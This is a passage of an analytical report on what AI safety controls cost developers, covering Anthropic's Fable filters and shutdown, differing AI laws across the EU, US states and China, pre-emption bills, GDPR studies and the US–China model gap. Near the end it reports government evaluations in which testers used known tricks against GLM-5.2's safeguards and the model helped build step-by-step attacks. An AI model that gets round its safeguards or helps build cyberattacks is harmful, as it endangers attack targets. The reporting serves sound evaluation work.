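|---|---|---|
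| From 9 June | Fable's answers on hacking and nearly all biology | Safeguard |
| From 9 June until later that week | Full help with building frontier models, without notice | Safeguard, made worse by secrecy |
| 12 June to 1 July | All use of Fable | Government order |
| From 1 July | Fable's answers to some routine coding requests | Safeguard tightened in response to the order |

When customers lost access to Fable in June, the government's complaint was that a filter had let something through, not that the filters were too strict. The new filter is harder to classify because it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic probably would not have added it so quickly without the government's order, so estimates of what customers lose through Anthropic's voluntary caution should exclude those extra false positives.

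Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were reacting more to what the models could do than to how Anthropic described its own, although an opponent of controls could argue that a company may invite such restrictions by publicly calling its model dangerous. The request to OpenAI also left customers who were looking for a replacement with one fewer alternative.

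The shutdown was total partly because Anthropic could not verify its customers. With that control, it might have kept serving Americans. Even then, compliance would have been difficult because the order also applied to foreign employees of American firms, including those who used Fable indirectly through a company's internal software.

Some effects of the order may also have outlasted it. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, describes European and Canadian leaders' alarm that American rules could cut off their projects. If foreign customers switched suppliers for that reason, a sales chart would show only that business fell after the launch of a heavily filtered model.

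### Did customers leave and come back?

Anthropic lost one very large customer over a safety restriction before Fable came out. The company objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that the dispute was heading for a federal court. The dispute is strong evidence that a control can lose a company business, although few customers can also stop their suppliers from buying. Also in June, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and had filed for a stock market listing, so the dispute had evidently not scared off investors.

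Anthropic's account of Fable's return gives no figures for customers or revenue. Anthropic's internal figures would also be hard to interpret, because the model had only three days of normal use before the shutdown and subscribers got it at no extra cost. When it returned, a promotion let them spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Heavy use in early July might therefore mean that customers had come back, or only that the model was cheap. If use fell after 19 July, the filters might have driven people away, or the cause might only be that some subscribers now had to pay.

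August offers a cleaner test. On 6 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in its own apps and on its own developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, then, similar customers could have the same model with two different filters. Suppose, with invented figures, that biology firms buying directly from Anthropic raise their weekly spending on Fable from $100,000 to $130,000 after the update, while similar firms still on the old filter go from $100,000 to $110,000. Both groups share $10,000 of growth, which leaves $20,000 as the estimated effect of the filter:

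($130,000 − $100,000) − ($110,000 − $100,000) = $20,000

The old filter would then have cost Anthropic about a fifth of those firms' earlier spending on Fable. The estimate would be too high if some firms switched from a cloud provider to Anthropic to get the looser filter. It also wouldn't measure losses from drug developers, because Fable still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

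Customers who gave up on Fable may have stayed with Anthropic. They could have switched to Opus 5, released later that summer, which answers biology questions without handing them to another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic also charges for the answer when another model replies in Fable's place. If that answer earns half as much as Fable's would have, diverting 5% of use reduces revenue by 2.5%, before counting anyone who leaves. The loss of profit could be smaller still, since a less capable model usually costs less to run.

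### Commercial benefits of safety

A safeguard can also win business or prevent a loss, but claims that it does so need the same standard of evidence. Buyers who bear the cost of accidents ought to pay more for a safer model, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's calculation. The Fable episode supports this only indirectly. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give looser filters to security and life science organisations that prove their identity. These organisations make the effort to apply because they want access to the model's abilities, so their interest doesn't show that they would pay extra for safety.

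The evidence on incidents is better. The suspension lasted eighteen days, about 5% of a year, so it removed roughly as much use of Fable as the filters would in a year if they diverted a full 5% of it. Customers could turn to Opus 4.8 in both cases. The suspension probably did more damage than this comparison suggests, because it was sudden and hit every customer at once, including firms that had built Fable into their own products.

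Prevention looks like a small burden compared with 18 days of lost sales. Anthropic built the new filter in under three weeks, and its main continuing drawback is more false positives in coding. But more caution at launch might not have prevented the order. Anthropic had already doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release, and it says that government testers considered both the old and new filters extraordinarily strong. No filter stops every attempt, so a different weakness might have led to the same order. The developers and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a weakness by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. If governments accept it, a minor flaw should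 be less likely to interrupt a developer's sales for 18 days.

A company also loses fewer customers when its rivals adopt similar controls, because customers who leave will meet filters elsewhere. Google and OpenAI already run their own filters, so any remaining disadvantage depends on how much stricter a company's filters are. Fable seems to have been at the strict end.

Anthropic's later choices are a further clue, since the company can see sales figures that outsiders can't. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable does. But Anthropic gave the more capable Opus 5.5 biology filters like Fable's, along with similar limits on building frontier models. If such filters were driving away a large share of its customers, the company would probably not have extended them to another product unless it thought the danger justified the loss.

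## Counting the cost of rules that differ between places

Fragmentation means that countries or states have different AI rules for the same product. A company that cites fragmentation as a reason to reject a safety control may accept the control itself but argue that meeting different requirements in the EU, California and New York costs too much. The actual cost depends on how the company responds. It can sell a single product that meets the strictest rule everywhere, build regional versions that each meet only the local rule, keep the product out of the strictest place, or wait until the rule is clearer.

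### One version or several

A second version has a fixed cost, because someone has to test it, keep its records, update it alongside the first and establish where each customer is. A company that sells one strict version avoids all this, but it bears the control's cost, including any lost customers, even on sales where no law requires the control. One version is therefore cheaper when

control's cost as a share of sales × sales in the looser places < yearly cost of a second version

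An invented company has sales of $100 million a year, $20 million of them in a place with a strict rule. Before any rule applies, its profit is 30% of sales. Selling in the strict place costs $1 million a year in legal work and record-keeping, and a second version of its product costs another $2 million. The table gives its yearly profit, including a third case in which only $5 million of sales come from the strict place.

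| Response | Control costs 1% of sales | Control costs 10% of sales | Control costs 1%, small strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version everywhere | $28.0 million | $19.0 million | $28.0 million |
| Regional versions | $26.8 million | $25.0 million | $27.0 million |
| Stay out of the strict place | $24.0 million | $24.0 million | $28.5 million |

With the cheap control, a second version would cost $2 million to save 1% of $80 million, or $800,000, so the company does better with one strict product. The break-even point is 2.5% of sales ($2 million ÷ $80 million). At 10%, the company does much better with regional versions. In the last case, the company earns $1.5 million a year in the strict market, less than the $2 million it costs to comply there with a single version, so it leaves.

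The break-even point also depends on company size. If a second version still costs $2 million, a company ten times as large should build one for any control that costs more than 0.25% of sales, while a company a tenth the size should build one only if the control costs more than 25%. Large companies can therefore more easily confine a control to the places that require it, while small ones have to choose between complying everywhere and leaving. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, similarly reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, expects inconsistent state rules to burden smaller businesses most and thinks some services may withdraw from difficult states.

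Waiting costs a company little before a law takes effect, because it can keep selling and risks only being unprepared. Postponing a launch costs more. In the first case, staying out of the market for a year loses $4 million. If entering also required a one-off $5 million of preparation, waiting a year would pay only if the company saw more than an 80% chance that lawmakers would drop the requirement in that time.

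The same table shows how much of the cost comes from differences between the rules. If every place adopted the strict rule, the company with the cheap control would still earn about $28 million, so fragmentation costs it almost nothing. The company with the expensive control would earn $19 million, $6 million less than it earns with regional versions, so it gains from the differences. If it asks for uniform rules, it presumably wants uniformly loose ones and objects to the cost of the control rather than to the differences.

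For a frontier developer, the cost of a second version depends on the kind of control. A filter runs alongside the model, so it is fairly easy to switch on in one country and off in another. If the control is removing dangerous material from the training data, a looser version would need its own training run. A public document can't have a regional version, since a safety plan published for California is readable everywhere.

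### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require technical documentation and a copyright policy for every model. The most powerful models also need evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A model counts as one of the most powerful if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details for companies that sign it.

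The AI part of the digital omnibus changed only the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. According to ACT, a trade association for small software companies, the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants therefore gained sixteen months, while a frontier developer got no extra time for its general-purpose models. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that some countries had not yet named their regulators. Companies therefore faced a deadline without knowing exactly how to meet it.

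California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above 10²⁶ as of May 2026 and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ therefore caught about six times as many models. These are outsiders' estimates and probably miss some models. None of the three models above 10²⁶ came from Anthropic, yet The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists Anthropic, along with OpenAI, among the developers that must register in New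 York.

Colorado instead regulates decisions about people. Its 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess each system every year. The state repealed that law before it took effect, according to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker. From January 2027, its replacement requires a deployer to tell people when software materially influences a decision about their job, loan or home. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain it within 30 days and, on request, offer a review by a person who can overrule the software, as far as is commercially reasonable. Developers need only give deployers information about the system's purpose, training data and limits. A court order has paused enforcement. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new law has no exemption for small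 businesses.

China regulates services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Under measures in force since August 2023, generated content must uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Research and internal use are exempt. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, companies check their models with test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The American state laws set no such limit on wrongful refusals. Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content.

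The table lists what each regime requires of a frontier developer. The EU and state entries, except Colorado's, come mainly from the CSIS comparison, which does not cover China.

| Regime | Public safety plan | Reporting serious incidents | Outside evaluation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, with the Code of Practice | Yes, possibly in summary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions | August 2025 |
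| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, with the same disclosure | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Independent audit | January 2027 |
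| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, information goes to deployers | None | None | January 2027 |
| China, public services | No, filing goes to the regulator | Prompt report of illegal content | Regulator reviews the filing | August 2023 |

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills (one of which the governor vetoed), the EU's code, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for the developer to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risk. Nearly all also require the developer to protect the model's weights. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' own policies already matched much of the EU's code. The developers covered would therefore do much of this work without a law, so that part belongs in the baseline.

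The regimes differ more in scope. The American bills define a catastrophe as roughly 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. Its code also has developers consider risks such as large-scale manipulation.

### Duplicated paperwork and real conflict

Two rules conflict only if no single course of action satisfies both. Different deadlines don't conflict, because a report filed within New York's 72 hours is also on time for California. But no regime is strictest on every point, so a developer that wants one procedure for the EU and the three states with frontier laws has to combine New York's 72 hours, the EU's two days for serious disruption to infrastructure, the EU's longer list of risks and Illinois's audit. The resulting procedure is stricter than any single law but complies with all of them.

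The standard cost model makes the duplicated work easy to estimate. Suppose a developer has ten reportable incidents a year and must report each to four authorities. Establishing the facts of an incident takes 100 hours, and adapting the report for each authority after the first takes 20. The duplication is then 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 hours, or $120,000 at $200 an hour. That is 0.024% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it would still be under a quarter of one percent if the true cost were ten times higher. The share would be larger for a young company that has trained a very large model but has little revenue. Such a company still has to report incidents in New York, although it is exempt from the heavier duties.

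New York adds its own filings. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists a disclosure statement renewed at least every two years and, under current guidance, a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The period for reporting an incident starts once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one occurred, so lawyers have to check whether it starts at the same point under each law.

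In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, says the state's law builds on California's to create a "unified benchmark". Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary, calls it "another unique state standard". The two laws share thresholds, but New York's 72-hour reporting deadline differs from California's. A clause reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lets a developer avoid the duplication by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, once one exists.

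Real conflicts are rarer, and the clearest arose within the EU. Checking an AI system for racial bias normally requires knowing people's race, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. A company could therefore struggle to test for bias without breaking a privacy rule. The omnibus now explicitly allows companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Industry groups complained to EU lawmakers of other possible conflicts between the AI Act and older product laws, which suggests that rules can be fragmented even within one jurisdiction.

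Schruers gives the American example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is awkward, but an outside service could check a document and tell the company only whether the user is old enough. The laws conflict only where they forbid that too.

The federal government has also alleged that some state AI laws conflict with federal law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order asking the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deception. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the commission voted to seek comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden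 wherever it conflicts with federal rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. By then Colorado had dropped the duty to guard against discrimination, the part of the old law most likely to make a company change an answer.

None of these conflicts concerns the frontier duties in the table. For those duties, "the rules conflict" usually means that complying takes extra forms.

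### The attempts at one American rule

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's December order then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" laws. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a leading Utah senator that it was categorically opposed to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill died. It had the same thresholds and reporting deadline as California's law, so a developer already complying with that law could have met much of the Utah bill at little extra cost.

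In June, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise. Their draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have hired licensed auditors every six months. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower and would bar new state obligations on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

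Since then the politics have moved towards the states. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked version of the bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Lawyers call a federal law like this a floor, whereas a ceiling would displace stricter state laws too. Under a floor, a developer could still face a stricter audit in Illinois, so rules would still differ between states, but by less.

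On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would replace state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and critical incident reports with federal versions, including periodic assessments by independent evaluators. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

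The draft was awkward for Anthropic because its earlier position had been more favourable to the states. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws but supported California's bill because Congress was too slow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes the company as writing in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute was about whether the draft was strong enough. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on enforcement and stronger in displacing state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also found it weaker in some respects but called it pretty reasonable, arguing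 that weakening the federal power to shut models down might make sense if one feared a president would abuse it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that pre-emption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to rewrite the language so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

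All of these bills focus on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are the kinds of work developers can most easily reuse across states. Replacing the state rules would therefore probably save only a modest amount. Audits could be an exception. A basic audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and a developer that needed separate audits for Illinois and Washington would pay twice, though a shared standard would let one audit serve both.

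The industry's estimate of the savings is much larger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA puts them at about $600 billion through 2035. The money would go to the federal government rather than to companies, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects if AI spreads faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But a company has to follow only the laws that cover its product, and for a frontier developer the main ones are the few in the table.

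Pre-emption can also remove a control before its replacement is ready. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this objection to a plan OpenAI published in June, under which Congress would adopt the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override those laws. Some of the plan's requirements depend on tests nobody has developed, such as a measure of how far AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress ended the state laws before the federal requirements were ready, developers would face weaker obligations in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules are operating.

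### Products held back from Europe

Several companies have brought AI products to Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about Bard's effects on privacy. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and launched a limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold from Europe a model that handled images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation.

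Apple's case offers more evidence about whether regulation caused a delay. In June 2024 the company announced that its AI features would not reach European iPhones that year because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes large platforms open some functions to rivals. American iPhone users got the features in October 2024 and European ones at the end of March 2025. Meanwhile, Europeans with a recent Mac could use them in American English, because the competition law covered Apple's phone software but not its Mac software. The same AI and privacy laws applied to both devices, so the difference is consistent with Apple's stated reason. But Apple was also fighting the competition law at the time and had an interest in showing Europeans what they were missing because of it.

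In each case where the company named a law or a regulator's request, it concerned privacy or competition, not AI safety. The AI Act's general-purpose rules did not yet apply to any of these products. The delays are good evidence that companies will hold products back from a large market for months, but weak evidence that a rule requiring filters or safety tests would cause such delays. A list of late launches also leaves out the many products that reached Europe on time.

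Regulators' pressure also produced changes. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. When it returned, Europeans had a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. A few days earlier, OpenAI had given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training, though the Italian order may not have been the reason for it.

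### What the GDPR did to firms

The EU's GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the best-measured example of one place adopting a much stricter digital rule than others. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model, they estimated that app users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. Some of the lost apps surely misused people's data, and the study does not estimate the value of the privacy gained.

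In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15%. The researchers calculated that firms behaved as if data had become 20% more expensive.

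The law also changed which suppliers websites used. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside suppliers for European visitors in the week after the law took effect. They tended to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers. A company that measured the effect of a new rule in its first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

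These studies apply to some AI laws better than others. The GDPR covers nearly every firm that handles personal data, including one-person app developers, and the losses fell heavily on small firms. The frontier laws don't cover small firms, so the app figures are a poor guide to their effects. The figures are a better warning about the AI Act's high-risk rules and Colorado's law, which both cover small companies. Even there, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants can pass some compliance costs on to paying customers, while many free apps had almost no revenue.

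### When a strict rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe firms applying EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires them to. In Bradford's account, this requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making separate versions must be impractical or cost the firm more than making one version that follows EU rules everywhere.

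Companies differed on whether to apply the GDPR outside the EU. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites and found that even those not legally bound by the GDPR cut back their contact with outside suppliers.

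Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread, particularly through large American companies selling high-risk systems. CSIS doubts that this spread explains why the frontier rules are similar. The 10²⁶ threshold in American state bills comes from a 2023 US presidential order, and many of the same experts, companies and campaigners worked on the laws in Europe and America. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported an early California bill and then led work on the EU's code. One of the CSIS writers now advises a group in the European Parliament, which if anything would be a reason to give Brussels more credit.

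CSIS thinks California's final text became a template for other states, and New York and Massachusetts moved towards it. The template was mild, since California's lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside evaluation. New York's lawmakers dropped the same requirement, along with a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition. States also seem to agree on a common text more easily when it requires less.

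Illinois's audit requirement may show whether stronger rules can spread too. An audit of a developer's safety plan covers its methods and staff, so the findings are useful far beyond Illinois, and it would make no sense for a developer to give up a state of nearly 13 million people to avoid a fee of a few hundred thousand dollars. One state could bring audits to every large frontier developer that sells there, unless Congress overrides the law. A filter that blocks a tenth of useful requests wouldn't spread this way, because a large company would switch it off wherever it was optional. A small company might leave a market that required it, and customers there would lose the product without gaining the filter's protection.

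Companies adopt a control more slowly when the rule behind it keeps changing. Some prepared for Colorado's first law by building risk-management programmes around recognised standards, partly because the statute offered a legal defence for doing so. Jones Walker advises keeping those programmes as sound practice, but the new law no longer offers that defence, and companies that did nothing saved the money. In Europe, companies that hurried to meet the August 2026 deadline could have taken another sixteen months. After two such postponements, a finance department has a reasonable argument for leaving the next preparations until the last moment, even for controls that would be worth adopting without a law.

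## Testing the argument that foreign rivals will not follow

A federal law could bind every American developer to the same rule, but not Chinese developers. Critics of safety controls therefore often shift their argument from commercial rivals to foreign ones. They argue that whoever builds the most capable AI will gain great military and economic power, and that a control on American or European developers would let China take the lead because it would not slow Chinese developers. The most capable systems would then come from companies with weaker controls, under a government that few of the people affected can vote out. If the critics are right, even someone who cares only about safety should oppose the control.

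*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided ban on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking) would "hand an enormous advantage to China". David Sacks applied the same reasoning to ordinary rules in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

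The argument needs four things to be true. The lead must be small enough to lose, the control must delay development by enough months to lose it, the rival must lack comparable controls, and the lead must make the world safer.

### How large the lead is

Researchers measure the lead in months by finding the American model that a Chinese model has matched and counting the time between their releases. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with several American models on the same tasks in software, science, mathematics and hacking. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December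 2025, so it was about six months behind. On hacking alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on which American model the researcher uses for comparison, because two models rarely have the same score. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March, scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8. The gap is about eight months counting from Gemini and seven and a half counting from o3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 explains that using Gemini overstates the gap and using o3 understates it, and prefers to fit a line through all the scores. Counting from OpenAI's first announcement of o3,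 in December 2024, would make the gap more than eleven months.

NDTV reported an estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made itself. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a figure from Epoch AI for the newest models.

| Estimate by | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
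| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, July 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | Leading Chinese open models and closed models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well on the size of the gap but not on whether it is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI reported in May that the gap was widening, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. The article also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. In late November, Tom's Hardware expected the gap to reach as much as nine months, because the United States had made it harder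 for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had tightened their defences against distillation.

Some estimates give the gap in benchmark scores instead of months, and these figures are much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. This kind of gap shrinks whenever a test gets too easy for both sides. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private programming test that neither developer could have practised on, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

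The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on which ability is measured. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, a result that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as resetting the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in cyberattacks. On 41 real browser weaknesses, it never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The cyber results matter more for concerns about military advantage.

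Planning for a lead of four to nine months is therefore reasonable. That estimate is based only on models that outsiders have been able to test, and the lead in unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

### How many months a control costs

Most controls would cause a small delay compared with a lead of that size. The table uses the longest delay each could plausibly cause. For the filter, this is the upper limit from Gan's conversion of computing power into time.

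| Control | Longest delay | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter | a day and a half | under 1% | about 1% |
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | six weeks | 20% | 35% |
| An audit during which all research stops | two months | 29% | 50% |
| A pause of one year | twelve months | 171% | 300% |

By the same conversion, Anthropic's 2025 filter would have caused a delay of about six weeks, so an inefficient filter can matter. The audit row deliberately overstates the usual delay, because auditors normally work while research continues. In that case the audit delays a product but not the country's progress. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes staff hours, which is very little on this scale.

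Delays can add up, though. If a developer stops all research for six weeks before each of three models a year, it loses about four months annually and uses up a seven-month lead in under two years, assuming the rival keeps its pace. If it trains the next model while the finished one waits for testing, it stays six weeks behind its original schedule, however many models it releases. Critics of a testing rule should say which kind of delay they expect.

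Even a full stop may cost less than it seems to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a follower that advances in two ways:

follower's speed = its own research + a fixed share of the gap, learned from the leader each month

When the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower slows down because it has less to learn from the leader. A follower six months behind then needs twelve months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, where both countries had been moving at a steady pace, a six-week halt shrinks the gap by about a fifth. The leader regains half of that loss about five months after restarting, because a follower with less to copy falls behind again.

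The twelve-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from it to conclude that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. If they are right and the follower relies entirely on its own research, it catches a halted leader in about six months, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. A country that paused alone for a year would then lose its lead well before the pause ended, so the argument about foreign rivals is a strong objection to such a pause.

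### Whether Chinese developers have controls

Chinese developers face controls, including the refusal tests and security assessments that China requires for public chatbots. But these rules apply to services in China, and much of what they forbid is political. Chinese developers have made fewer public commitments on the dangers that American frontier laws address. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and none is Chinese.

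In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Both models' weights are public, so anyone running a copy can remove the safeguards.

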